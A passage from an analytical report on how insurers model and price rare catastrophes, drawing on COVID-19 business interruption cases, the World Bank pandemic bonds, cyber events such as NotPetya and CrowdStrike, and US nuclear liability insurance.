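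| Reinsurer | COVID-19 losses, 2020 | Of which life and health | COVID-19 losses, 2021 | Of which life and health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | €3.4bn | €0.4bn | About €1bn | €0.8bn |
| Swiss Re | $3.9bn | $1.0bn | $2.0bn | Most |

A year into the pandemic, insurers still did not know how much they owed. Companies had reported nearly $30 billion in losses by March 2021, but figures from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2021) imply that the midpoint of public estimates was about twice that. Swiss Re's *How can we build resilience in the wake of COVID-19?* explains that for life insurance, its teams built a model from data on deaths in the population, while for property insurance, they looked up cancelled events, read contract wordings and asked lawyers to interpret them.

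Much of the legal trouble concerned business interruption insurance, which replaces the income a firm loses when it cannot trade. It usually requires physical damage, such as from a fire. Many British policies also covered closures caused by an infectious disease near the premises or ordered by the authorities. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and that many believed they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

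The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, and eight insurers agreed to take part. The case affected about 700 policies from over 60 insurers and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021). The courts examined 21 sample wordings, and the case ended with the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

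A typical clause covered losses resulting from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The court agreed with the insurers that this covered only the effects of cases inside that circle. But it rejected their argument that the local cases had not caused the closure because the government would have imposed the lockdown without them. It held that the government had acted in response to all the cases in the country, and that each was an equally effective cause. A business therefore needed to show only that there had been at least one case within its circle when the government acted.

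The judges also had to decide how much a covered business had lost. Most policies contained a "trends clause", which compares actual income with what the business would have earned if the insured event had not happened. The court ruled that this comparison should assume there was no pandemic at all, rather than only no cases within 25 miles. A restaurant that normally earns £100,000 a month and earned nothing in lockdown would therefore have an insured loss of £100,000 a month. If the comparison had removed only the cases within 25 miles, the lockdown would still have happened and the insured loss would have been zero.

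To do so, it had to overrule a 2010 decision about an Orient-Express hotel in New Orleans that a hurricane had damaged. Under that decision, the insurer did not have to pay for income the hotel would have lost anyway because the city around it was damaged. Lord Leggatt, who had been one of the arbitrators in the hotel case, and Lord Hamblen, the judge who had upheld the result, wrote the main judgment in 2021 that declared it wrong. An insurer that relied on the 2010 decision when it sold a policy would have been reading the law correctly at the time.

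The insurers won some points. For example, mere hindrance was not enough where a policy's wording required "inability to use" the premises. But by March 2023 they had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements and another £295 million in interim payments on unsettled claims, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). These totals exclude contracts for large risks.

A hypothetical portfolio shows how badly insurers can misprice such cover. An insurer has 10,000 policies that each pay £50,000 if disease closes the business. It assumes that closures are local and independent, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for each policy. The average annual loss is then £500,000, and the 1-in-200 loss is a little under £1 million. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a national lockdown that triggers every policy, the average annual loss rises to £5.5 million, and a lockdown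 would cost the insurer £500 million. The insurer was exposed to this accumulation from the day it sold the policies but did not include it in the price.

A perfect forecast of infections and deaths would not have corrected this error. The pandemic models treated closures as something that reduces losses, but closures caused the losses that business interruption insurers faced. Besides modelling the hazard, an insurer has to work out which policies the event would trigger and how a court would read them. An insurer of AI developers would depend even more on the courts, because a liability policy pays only when someone has a legal claim against the customer.

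### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Parametric insurance can avoid arguments over wording because it pays a fixed amount when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the actual loss. The World Bank (2017) used this method when it issued the first pandemic bonds. Aid had arrived late in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and the bank wanted money for poor countries to be ready in advance. Investors bought $320 million of these catastrophe bonds, and reinsurers took on another $105 million through swaps, contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. Donor countries paid the premiums. AIR modelled the risk and later calculated whether an outbreak had met the conditions for payment.

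The bonds came in two classes. Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses. Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases. The modelled figures come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of catastrophe bonds:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Interest above LIBOR, a benchmark rate | 6.50% | 11.10% |
| Modelled chance of any payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
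| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Maximum payout for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Paid for COVID-19 | $45.8m | $150m |

Artemis gives slightly higher interest margins than the World Bank, 6.9% and 11.5%.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There were at least 250 cases on a rolling count, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
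- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The number of cases in the eligible countries was growing exponentially.

The outbreak officially began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24. In early April, AIR made its first calculation and found that the growth condition had not been met. Artemis suggests that the decline in China, an eligible country, may have held the figure down. AIR then made a second calculation and reported on April 16 that growth had turned positive as of March 31. This was five weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank allocated to 64 countries on April 27. The countries had received all of the money by the end of September.

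The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people, but the bonds paid nothing. The death toll in Congo was high enough, but the conditions also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. A separate fund, financed by donors, paid $50 million towards fighting the outbreak.

This is an example of basis risk, which *Financial Resilience to Pandemics through Social Reinsurance* (Boado-Penas, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as the difference between the trigger and the actual loss. A contract can also pay when there is little damage. For earthquakes the gap can be fairly small. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund announced its payment within hours because the trigger depended on the earthquake's magnitude. Pandemic triggers use counts of cases and deaths, which depend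 on how much a country tests and how well its government responds, so a country that spends heavily to contain an outbreak may miss the payment.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, said the bonds' triggers "had to be late" and convoluted to make a payout less likely (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*). Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, thought the scheme unnecessary, "like me insuring my toaster". Gunther Kraut of Munich Re replied that the premiums were reasonable for the risk.

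The modelled figures support Kraut on price. If the expected losses are yearly, as is usual in this market, they total about $21 million a year for the bonds and swaps together. Donors paid $107.2 million over roughly three years, or about $36 million a year, which is about 1.7 times the expected loss. That is a modest risk load for rare events. The payout also doesn't show that the model was badly wrong, since a 9.44% yearly chance amounts to about 26% over three years.

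The criticism of the trigger is harder to answer. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that the rules imposed a wait of more than 14 weeks. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the estimated monthly cost of an effective response grew from $5 million to $490 million in about four months. The World Bank can reply that the money was not late for the poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported COVID-19 cases when the last condition was met. This is a fair point, but those countries also did little testing, so the reported figure may understate their share of cases.

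Summers's objection was the strongest. The Center for Global Development found that the World Bank's yearly payments to countries had changed by more than $430 million in all but one of the previous nine years. The Bank could therefore easily have borne a loss of that size itself. The objection is weaker when such a loss would bankrupt the buyer.

Investors were also disappointed. At the launch, Guy Carpenter's chief executive had promoted pandemics as a "non-correlating class of risk", meaning that losses would not coincide with falls in financial markets, but in 2020 they did. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired that July.

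### Newer models and policies

Modelling firms have since revised their pandemic models. Sawhney, in *Building a new frontier in pandemic risk modeling post COVID-19*, describes a new Moody's RMS model that treats coronaviruses separately and allows immunity to fade. It also simulates lockdowns that tighten as hospitals fill up, so it comes closer to the event that hurt business interruption insurers. But it is for life and health insurers, and Verisk likewise describes the current version of AIR's model as covering risk to health and life.

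Boado-Penas and colleagues propose a contract for governments that would guarantee a payment at the start of a pandemic. Later payments would continue only while infections spread no faster than a benchmark drawn from comparable countries. This would address both the delay and the weaker incentive to contain the disease. They have not tried to set a market price for the contract.

Some insurers now sell explicit cover for closures. The broker Gallagher offers British businesses a policy, underwritten by Munich Re, that pays for lost income if the WHO declares an international health emergency and the UK authorities impose restrictions. Premiums start at £5,000. Because the trigger explicitly includes the government's decision, courts should have less to interpret.

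Setting a premium is still difficult, because it requires an estimate of how often governments will close businesses, and COVID-19 is the only modern case on a global scale. Lloyd's (2024), the London insurance market, published a scenario in which a pandemic costs the world economy $13.6 trillion over five years, mainly through lockdowns and travel restrictions. The scenario's expected loss of $396 billion implies a probability of about 3% in five years, or roughly once in 170 years. That seems low given that the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 came about a century apart, though the scenario need not match either.

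Schanz's *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk*, a report for an association of insurers, concludes that the industry cannot insure pandemic business interruption alone, partly because nobody can model and price it. The Munich Re policy suggests that this claim about modelling and pricing is too strong for small amounts of cover. The report also argues that the largest losses would threaten insurers' solvency. That argument holds even if the policies are priced correctly, because a single national lockdown could trigger every such policy in the country.

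## Cyber attacks and outages: losses through shared technology

A property insurer can protect itself against hurricanes by spreading its policies across many regions. This does not work for cyber insurance, because a dentist in Ohio and a car dealer in Spain may use the same software and lose it on the same morning. Cyber policies cover the costs of computer attacks and failures, such as lost income, data recovery, ransoms and lawsuits. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) estimates that worldwide cyber premiums were $16.6 billion in 2024.

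Businesses also rely on the same few AI models, so cyber models are the most similar existing models to one for AI failures. The Federal Insurance Office's *Study of Small Insurer Competitiveness in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Marketplace* (2025) dates the first commercial cyber modelling tools to 2015, so the field is still new.

### From addresses to dependencies

A cyber model keeps the four modules but replaces the map of buildings with a map of dependencies, which links each insured firm to its cloud services, operating systems and software suppliers. The event set lists failures in this shared technology. The second module produces a footprint, the share of firms that a failure reaches, instead of wind speeds. The third estimates how long each firm is down and what that costs, and the fourth applies the policy terms.

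Take an invented insurer with 10,000 policyholders, each of which loses $50,000 for every day it cannot trade. The policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of 12 hours. A ransomware gang finds a flaw in a file-transfer program:

1. The dependency map shows that 800 policyholders use the program.
2. Half of them install the fix in time. The gang attacks 40% of the rest, so it hits 160 firms.
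3. Of these, 100 have working backups and recover in four days. The other 60 need 15 days. Each firm also spends $200,000 on investigators and data recovery.
4. After the waiting period, the insurer owes $375,000 to each firm with backups and $925,000 to each firm without them, or $93 million in total.

If the gang had attacked all 400 firms that lacked the fix, the insurer would have owed $232.5 million.

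In a cloud outage, one failure stops every dependent firm at once, and the loss depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose that 3,000 of the policyholders use the same cloud data centres and 1,800 of them cannot trade without them:

| Length of outage | Income lost | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $37.5m | Nothing |
| 24 hours | $90m | $45m |
| 72 hours | $270m | $225m |

An outage that lasts three times as long costs the insurer five times as much. These claims fall under contingent business interruption, which covers income lost because a supplier failed. Guy Carpenter notes that European policies often restrict this cover, sometimes to named cloud providers.

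The dependency map is often incomplete, whereas a property modeller knows at least which city a building is in. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) compared three vendors' models on a sample of 50,000 insured risks, and fewer than 10% came with data on the technology the firm used. Vendors fill such gaps with their own assumptions, which differ most for small firms.

### NotPetya and silent cyber cover

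In June 2017 the Russian government launched NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts the economic loss at about $10 billion. WannaCry, another attack that year, caused economic losses of about $4 billion but insured losses of only $50 million to $60 million, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*. NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion, partly because it hit larger companies with more insurance.

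The size of the insured loss took more than a year to become clear. Property Claim Services (PCS), a Verisk unit that estimates industry-wide losses, first put the loss for the drug maker Merck alone at $275 million, a figure reported a few months after the attack (Artemis, *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*). By May 2018 PCS put the loss from all victims at $2.7 billion. By November the total had passed $3 billion, including $2 billion for Merck (Evans, 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*).

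The first figure came from a service that tracked losses under policies that named cyber risks, and it was a good estimate of those losses. PCS later put Merck's loss under such policies at $250 million. The other $1.75 billion fell under silent cover, mostly in property policies that paid for business interruption. Across all victims, silent cover made up roughly 85% to 90% of the insured loss. A perfect model of the cyber insurance market would therefore have missed most of what insurers paid.

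The number of infected firms was also a poor predictor of the loss from NotPetya. Verisk found that two companies accounted for more than 80% of the loss, and that without them the attack would have cost insurers about as much as a severe hailstorm in one US state.

Some insurers refused to pay, invoking clauses that exclude acts of war. Merck did not settle its $1.4 billion claim until January 2024, according to a report that Trout cites. Meanwhile, insurers began to exclude cyber losses from other kinds of policy and to define more carefully what a cyber policy covers (Carrier Management, 2020). In Insurance Journal's *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya* (2020), one specialist warned that it is dangerous for insurers to include partial cyber cover in another policy.

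Liability claims appeared last. Two years after the attack, when the property claims had mostly stabilised, FedEx shareholders sued over the attack's effect on a subsidiary. Verisk calculated that if FedEx's entire economic loss of about $1 billion became an insured loss, the industry's total would rise by more than 30%. An insurer covering AI developers' liability would mainly face late claims of this kind.

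### CrowdStrike and later events

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in damage to Fortune 500 companies. Within weeks, several firms had estimated the insured loss:

| Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300m to $1bn |
| CyberCube, a cyber modelling firm | $400m to $1.5bn |
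| Coalition, a cyber insurer | $270m to $960m |

The waiting periods kept claims low. They typically last 4 to 12 hours, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), and firms restored about 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage hit less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

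The estimates agree fairly well, but they are a weak test of the models because, like AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, they came after the event. By then the cause and the fix were known. The models also dealt mainly with attacks rather than accidents. To estimate the loss, Guy Carpenter (2024) took simulated attacks on similar technology, counted only the lost income, and rescaled the footprint and severity by hand. Before July 2024, an insurer relying on the event set alone would have had little warning of an accident like this.

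Two other events show how poorly the number of affected organisations predicts the loss. Criminals exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023 and attacked Change Healthcare, which processes US medical payments, in 2024:

| | MOVEit | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations affected | About 2,620 | About 63,000 |
| Guy Carpenter's preliminary insured loss | $500m | $50m |
| PCS's expected insured loss | Over $250m | Over $250m |

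The PCS figures come from Artemis' *PCS designates Change Healthcare & MOVEit as cyber catastrophe loss events* (2024). The two organisations' figures for Change Healthcare differed by a factor of at least five, even though the attack had already happened.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) lists the main events of 2024 and 2025, including a 2025 attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, but still considers NotPetya the most notable worldwide. In 2025, ransomware in shared airport software disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Dyson reports that it was unclear whether the airports had cyber insurance or whether the disruption would trigger it. None of these events resembled the catastrophes at the far end of the models' curves.

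### Three models and one portfolio

Guy Carpenter ran three vendors' models on the same portfolio, built to represent the entire cyber insurance market:

| Model | Loss exceeded with a chance of 1 in 50 | Loss exceeded with a chance of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9bn | $45.6bn |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3bn | $24.1bn |
| Moody's | $6.7bn | $20.1bn |

The highest 1-in-200 loss is 2.3 times the lowest, but the models differ more on frequency. CyberCube's model puts the yearly chance of losing more than $24.9 billion at 2%, while the other two put it below 0.5%. A reinsurance layer that attaches at that level is therefore at least four times as likely to face a claim in CyberCube's model as in the others.

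Experience is unlikely to settle this question soon. A Guidewire product manager, quoted by Guy Carpenter, argues that each year without a major cyber event "tells us something too". Each such year does add evidence, but only a little. It would take almost 200 of them to favour a yearly chance of 0.5% over one of 2% by 20 to 1.

A cautious insurer can hold enough capital for the highest of the three curves, although this is expensive. It would find it harder to base its prices on that curve, because competitors who believe the lowest one will offer cheaper cover.

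Guy Carpenter traces the spread to different views of how many firms an event would hit and how often events occur. These views depend heavily on expert judgement because there has been no catastrophe to calibrate against. CyberCube and Munich Re, for example, surveyed cybersecurity specialists on how well organisations would withstand a widespread event, and used the answers in their models. The judgements can change quickly. In one round of updates, Guidewire removed some of the most severe events from its event set so that the extremes would be plausible, while CyberCube raised its largest losses considerably. The models differed little on the effect of policy limits, which insurers set themselves.

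Coalition criticised an earlier version of the comparison for using an artificial portfolio, arguing that substitutes for real technology data, such as a firm's revenue band, may distort or inflate the losses. This is a fair objection to the size of the losses, but it does not explain why the results differ so much, because all three models used the same portfolio.

A user who runs only one model will not see this spread. The Federal Insurance Office applied a cyber model to an artificial portfolio of small US insurers. It found an average annual loss of $209.8 million, a 1-in-20 loss of $427.8 million and a 1-in-1,000 loss of over $1.5 billion. The arithmetic gives the first figure more precision than current knowledge of cyber catastrophes supports.

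### The $3.5 trillion scenario

Lloyd's (2023) published a much larger scenario, developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. The world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, an average of three versions weighted by their probabilities:

| Version | Economic loss | Stated probability | Stated return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2tn | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
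| Severe | Roughly $9tn (implied by the average) | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16tn | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

The last two columns conflict. Lloyd's describes the percentages as chances over the next five years, but a 3.32% chance over five years means about one event in 150 years. A once-in-30-years event has about a 16% chance of happening within five years. The frequency, and therefore the expected yearly loss, differs by a factor of about five depending on which reading is correct.

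Lloyd's says only that the probabilities rest on "several risk factors". The round return periods suggest that the researchers may have chosen three conventional levels of rarity and then designed an event to fit each. That would be reasonable for a stress test, since an insurer can work out what it would owe in each version without believing the probability. But multiplying these percentages by a loss would not give a reliable premium. Most of the $3.5 trillion would be uninsured, given that cyber premiums were only about $9 billion the year before.

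### What steady loss ratios show

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more optimistic about cyber pricing, based on insurers' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums). Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. The US cyber market's ratio was 32.4% in 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. Even the worst-hit insurers of large and complex cyber risks rarely went above about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout concludes that insurers price cyber risk well in aggregate, though not necessarily for each customer.

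NotPetya does not support this conclusion. According to Artemis, only a little over $300 million of the loss fell on policies that named cyber risks. The 2017 loss ratio stayed low because property insurers paid most of the loss, so the low ratio is not evidence that cyber insurers had charged enough for such an attack. CrowdStrike did test cyber policies, but the test was small, as CyberCube estimated that it would cost insurers 3% to 10% of a year's premiums.

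Policy terms also keep the ratios low, as Trout acknowledges. Besides war, cyber policies commonly exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids, and many set low limits on particular kinds of loss. CyberCube calculated that strict wording on widespread events could reduce the 1-in-100 loss for US cyber insurers by up to 65%. Such wording makes cover easier to price and reduces the capital insurers must hold, but it doesn't reduce the damage, and victims bear the losses it excludes.

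Exclusions can also be hard to apply. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that the source and motive of a cyberattack are often unclear for some time, which makes it hard to tell war from terrorism or crime. The federal terrorism backstop has the same problem because it requires a public finding about who was responsible. The backstop also excludes professional errors and omissions insurance, which many technology companies buy to cover claims that their services caused harm.

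Above all, an insurer can learn little from loss ratios about catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose it collects $1 billion a year in premiums and pays $450 million in ordinary claims, and a catastrophe would cost it another $3 billion. Its long-run loss ratio is 48% if the catastrophe comes once in 100 years on average, but 75%, well above the target, if it comes once in ten. Even at the higher frequency, there is a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, during which the insurer would report a loss ratio of 45% each year.

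Trout attributes the one clear failure, a sharp rise in loss ratios in 2020 and 2021, to the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminals exploited security gaps created by remote work. This may well be the cause, and ratios have since recovered. But the claims were for cyber attacks under cyber policies, and insurers had not charged enough for them. A sound price for catastrophe cover has to allow for unusual events outside the insurer's field.

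Loss ratios are much better evidence on ordinary claims, because insurers see enough of them to learn from. Even for ordinary claims, conditions can change quickly. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, shows that US cyber premiums fell by 7% in 2024 while the number of claims rose by almost 40%.

### Cheaper reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

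The price of catastrophe cover has fallen too. The American Academy of Actuaries cites a 32% drop in January 2026 in risk-adjusted rates for cyber reinsurance that pays above an attachment point. It attributes the drop to low losses and reinsurers' eagerness for the business. Modelled losses had risen, at least in Guy Carpenter's comparisons, where the range for 1-in-200 losses went from $15.6–33.4 billion in one edition to $20.1–45.6 billion in the next, partly because insurers had sold more cover. Competition can therefore lower prices even when modelled losses have not fallen, as Clark described for hurricanes.

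Investors have also begun to take on cyber risk through catastrophe bonds. The insurers Beazley and Chubb each issued one in December 2025, and the reinsurer Hannover Re issued one for cloud outages in March 2026. Verisk explained in 2019 that such investors had long stayed away because they feared that liability claims could take years to resolve and tie up their money. It suggested bonds that exclude some kinds of claim, such as lawsuits against directors. Such bonds are easier to sell but offer little to an AI developer, which mainly needs cover for lawsuits.

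### AI-assisted attacks

Dyson reports that by mid-2026 insurers were worried that criminals would use AI agents to find and exploit software flaws quickly enough to cause mass claims, though one market participant had not "seen it so much yet". The launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find such flaws, had made them wary. Tom Draper of Coalition argued that insurers should scan for these flaws themselves when choosing customers, because otherwise the customers' losses will raise the insurer's loss ratio.

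A modeller can represent cheaper attacks by raising the yearly rate of events. Faster attacks enlarge the footprint because they reach more firms before those firms fix the flaw. Moody's model of ransomware and other contagious malware already includes how quickly firms patch, or install fixes.

Suppose that the share of firms still unpatched after t days is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time they take to patch. Compare a typical group that takes 20 days on average with a fast group that takes five:

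| Attack comes after | Typical firms still exposed | Fast firms still exposed | Reduction in risk from fast patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 3 days | 86% | 55% | 36% |

If attackers need three days instead of 30, the footprint among typical firms almost quadruples. A model calibrated on slower attacks would set the premium far too low, even if it predicted the number of attacks correctly. It would also give too large a discount to firms that patch quickly. The right discount for patching depends on how fast attackers work, and AI agents could change that speed, whereas the discount for hurricane shutters did not depend on how often storms came.

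## Nuclear power: compulsory liability insurance with few accidents

Nuclear insurers have had even fewer disasters to learn from than cyber insurers, but the reactors they insure change slowly and stay in one place. US law also requires the owner of every large reactor to buy liability insurance.

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but Trout notes that utilities largely refused without affordable insurance. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) reports that insurers had no accident record to work from and would provide only $60 million of cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited a reactor owner's liability for an accident to $560 million. Insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government covered the other $500 million at low rates. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux,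 Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law was meant to ensure there was money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. Congress has renewed the Act several times, most recently extending it through 2065.

### Three layers of money

Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the source of the second layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for 2025:

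| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500m per site |
| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | Up to $158m per reactor, or about $15bn from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge on the second | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750m in total |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress must consider further relief | Not fixed |

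The law ties the first layer to the maximum liability insurance that private insurers will offer (OpenJurist). The second layer is retrospective premiums, which owners pay only if an accident exhausts the first. Owners owe an equal share for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would owe about $26 million for each reactor they own, whichever reactor had the accident. If it caused $20 billion, insurers and owners together would pay about $16.3 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the other $3.7 billion. Once payments passed 15% of the available money, a federal court would have to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

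The Act also channels liability to the operator. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident. In the United States, a supplier can also be liable, but the operator's insurance pays. If a faulty valve caused a release of radiation, victims' claims would go to the same insurance pool whether they blamed the utility or the valve maker. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know in advance which policy will pay and avoid the silent cover that made up most of the insured loss from NotPetya.

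### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks the accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. An event tree, the method Woo proposed for nuclear terrorism, traces what could follow a mishap as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the faults that could cause it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, data on component failures and human errors have expanded massively since the first assessments.

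Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in ten years on average. It needs electricity to cool its core, which holds the nuclear fuel, and it has two diesel generators as a backup. The fault tree for the generators, with invented numbers, works like this:

1. Each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start and a 1% chance of stopping too soon, or about 2% in total.
2. If these faults are independent, the chance that both generators fail is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%.
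3. There is also a 0.1% chance that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both.
4. The chance of losing all backup power is therefore about 0.14%.

The event tree uses that result. If the generators fail, workers have a 90% chance of restoring outside power before the core overheats:

| Generators | Outside power restored in time? | Outcome | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Safe | 0.09986 |
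| Fail | Yes | Safe | 0.000126 |
| Fail | No | Core damage | 0.000014 |

Core damage from this cause would occur about once in 71,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

The shared cause looks minor but accounts for most of the risk. Leaving it out would lower the estimate to one accident in 250,000 reactor-years. A third generator would cut the chance that all of them fail independently by 98%, but it would cut the chance of core damage by only 28% if bad fuel could still stop all three. An insurer therefore needs a good estimate of shared failures to set a discount for the extra generator.

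### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. It concluded that most meltdowns would not kill anyone at the time of the accident. The worst accident it considered, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion in property damage.

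Wood points out that nobody using the method can be sure of having listed every way an accident might start, and any omission makes the total too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed nuclear power, made rough corrections that raised the expected damage about 60-fold. The Commission later withdrew the study as an official document.

Later assessments had problems too. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri share the same design, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found that some events were reported to be 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. It attributed the difference to a lack of minimum standards for the calculations. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considered the regulator's use of such assessments reasonable but warned against making them the main basis for decisions, because there were so few accidents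 to check them against.

### Did insurers judge better than engineers?

Trout argues that insurers judged the risk of serious core damage more accurately than officials did, but the two documents used as evidence support a much weaker claim. The first, a 1981 study, found that insurers' premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, a rate 50 times the official estimate. The second is a 1992 report, which Trout cites as proof that the insurers were closer to the truth.

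The first is by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They wanted to price insurance for dismantling reactors after accidents, and they worked backwards from existing premiums. Leaving out small claims and some adjustments, their method was:

Implied frequency = premium × share left after expenses ÷ average major loss

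The average liability premium in 1981 was $380,000 per reactor, of which expenses took about 30%. With an average major loss of $92.5 million, the implied frequency of a major loss is about 1 in 350. Allowing for investment income and refunds, and comparing the result with property insurance premiums, led to a final estimate of about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

These figures are for large insurance losses, not core damage. For liability insurance, a major event was any accident that cost the insurers between $25 million and the policy limit of $160 million. For property insurance, it was a loss that used up the full $300 million of cover. The Reactor Safety Study counted core melts, most of which it estimated would cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. Chernick and colleagues warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable.

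Their estimate also came after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but people living nearby claimed for lost income and other economic harm. By 1981 insurers had paid or set aside about $78 million for the accident, compared with less than $350,000 for all other liability incidents at reactors. The researchers used the accident to choose the $25 million threshold, and insurers knew about it when they set the 1981 premiums. Large US reactors had by then operated for 416 reactor-years, so dividing the one accident by that total would also have given about 1 in 400.

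Premiums set before the accident are better evidence of what insurers foresaw. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, made a similar calculation for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $1,000 for each $1 million of cover between $40 million and $95 million. After expenses, $580 of that was left for claims, which implied an accident frequency of about 1 in 1,700. For an accident costing $25 million, the premiums implied a frequency of about 1 in 1,060.

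Wood compared this with the $25 million settlement at Three Mile Island, which came after about 500 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study's figures implied one accident that costly every 33,000 reactor-years, and so a 1.5% chance of seeing one so soon. That is fairly strong evidence that the study was too optimistic. It is weaker evidence that the insurers were right, because one accident in 500 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any rate from about one in 90 reactor-years to one in 20,000.

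It is also unclear how much of the premium was risk load. Chernick and colleagues assumed there was none beyond what the expense share might already include. They argued that even the largest possible loss would cost the insurers they examined only about 4% of a year's profits. Including a load of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier examples, on a pool of 70 reactors would only roughly halve the implied frequency, from 1 in 350 to 1 in 700.

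Minimum prices are a bigger problem. Wood notes that the price per $1 million of cover stopped falling once cover reached $40 million, although larger accidents should be rarer. The manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. At that price, Denenberg's method gives a chance of 1 in 1,700, even if the insurers believe it is one in a million.

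### What the near misses showed

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) is a memo by the regulator's staff on near misses. It doesn't mention insurers. The work behind it began after reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study recommended making more use of operating data, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefing. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed the reports that plant operators must file when something goes wrong. For each serious incident, analysts estimated the chance that it would have led to core damage. Adding up these chances gives an accident rate that does not depend only on actual accidents.

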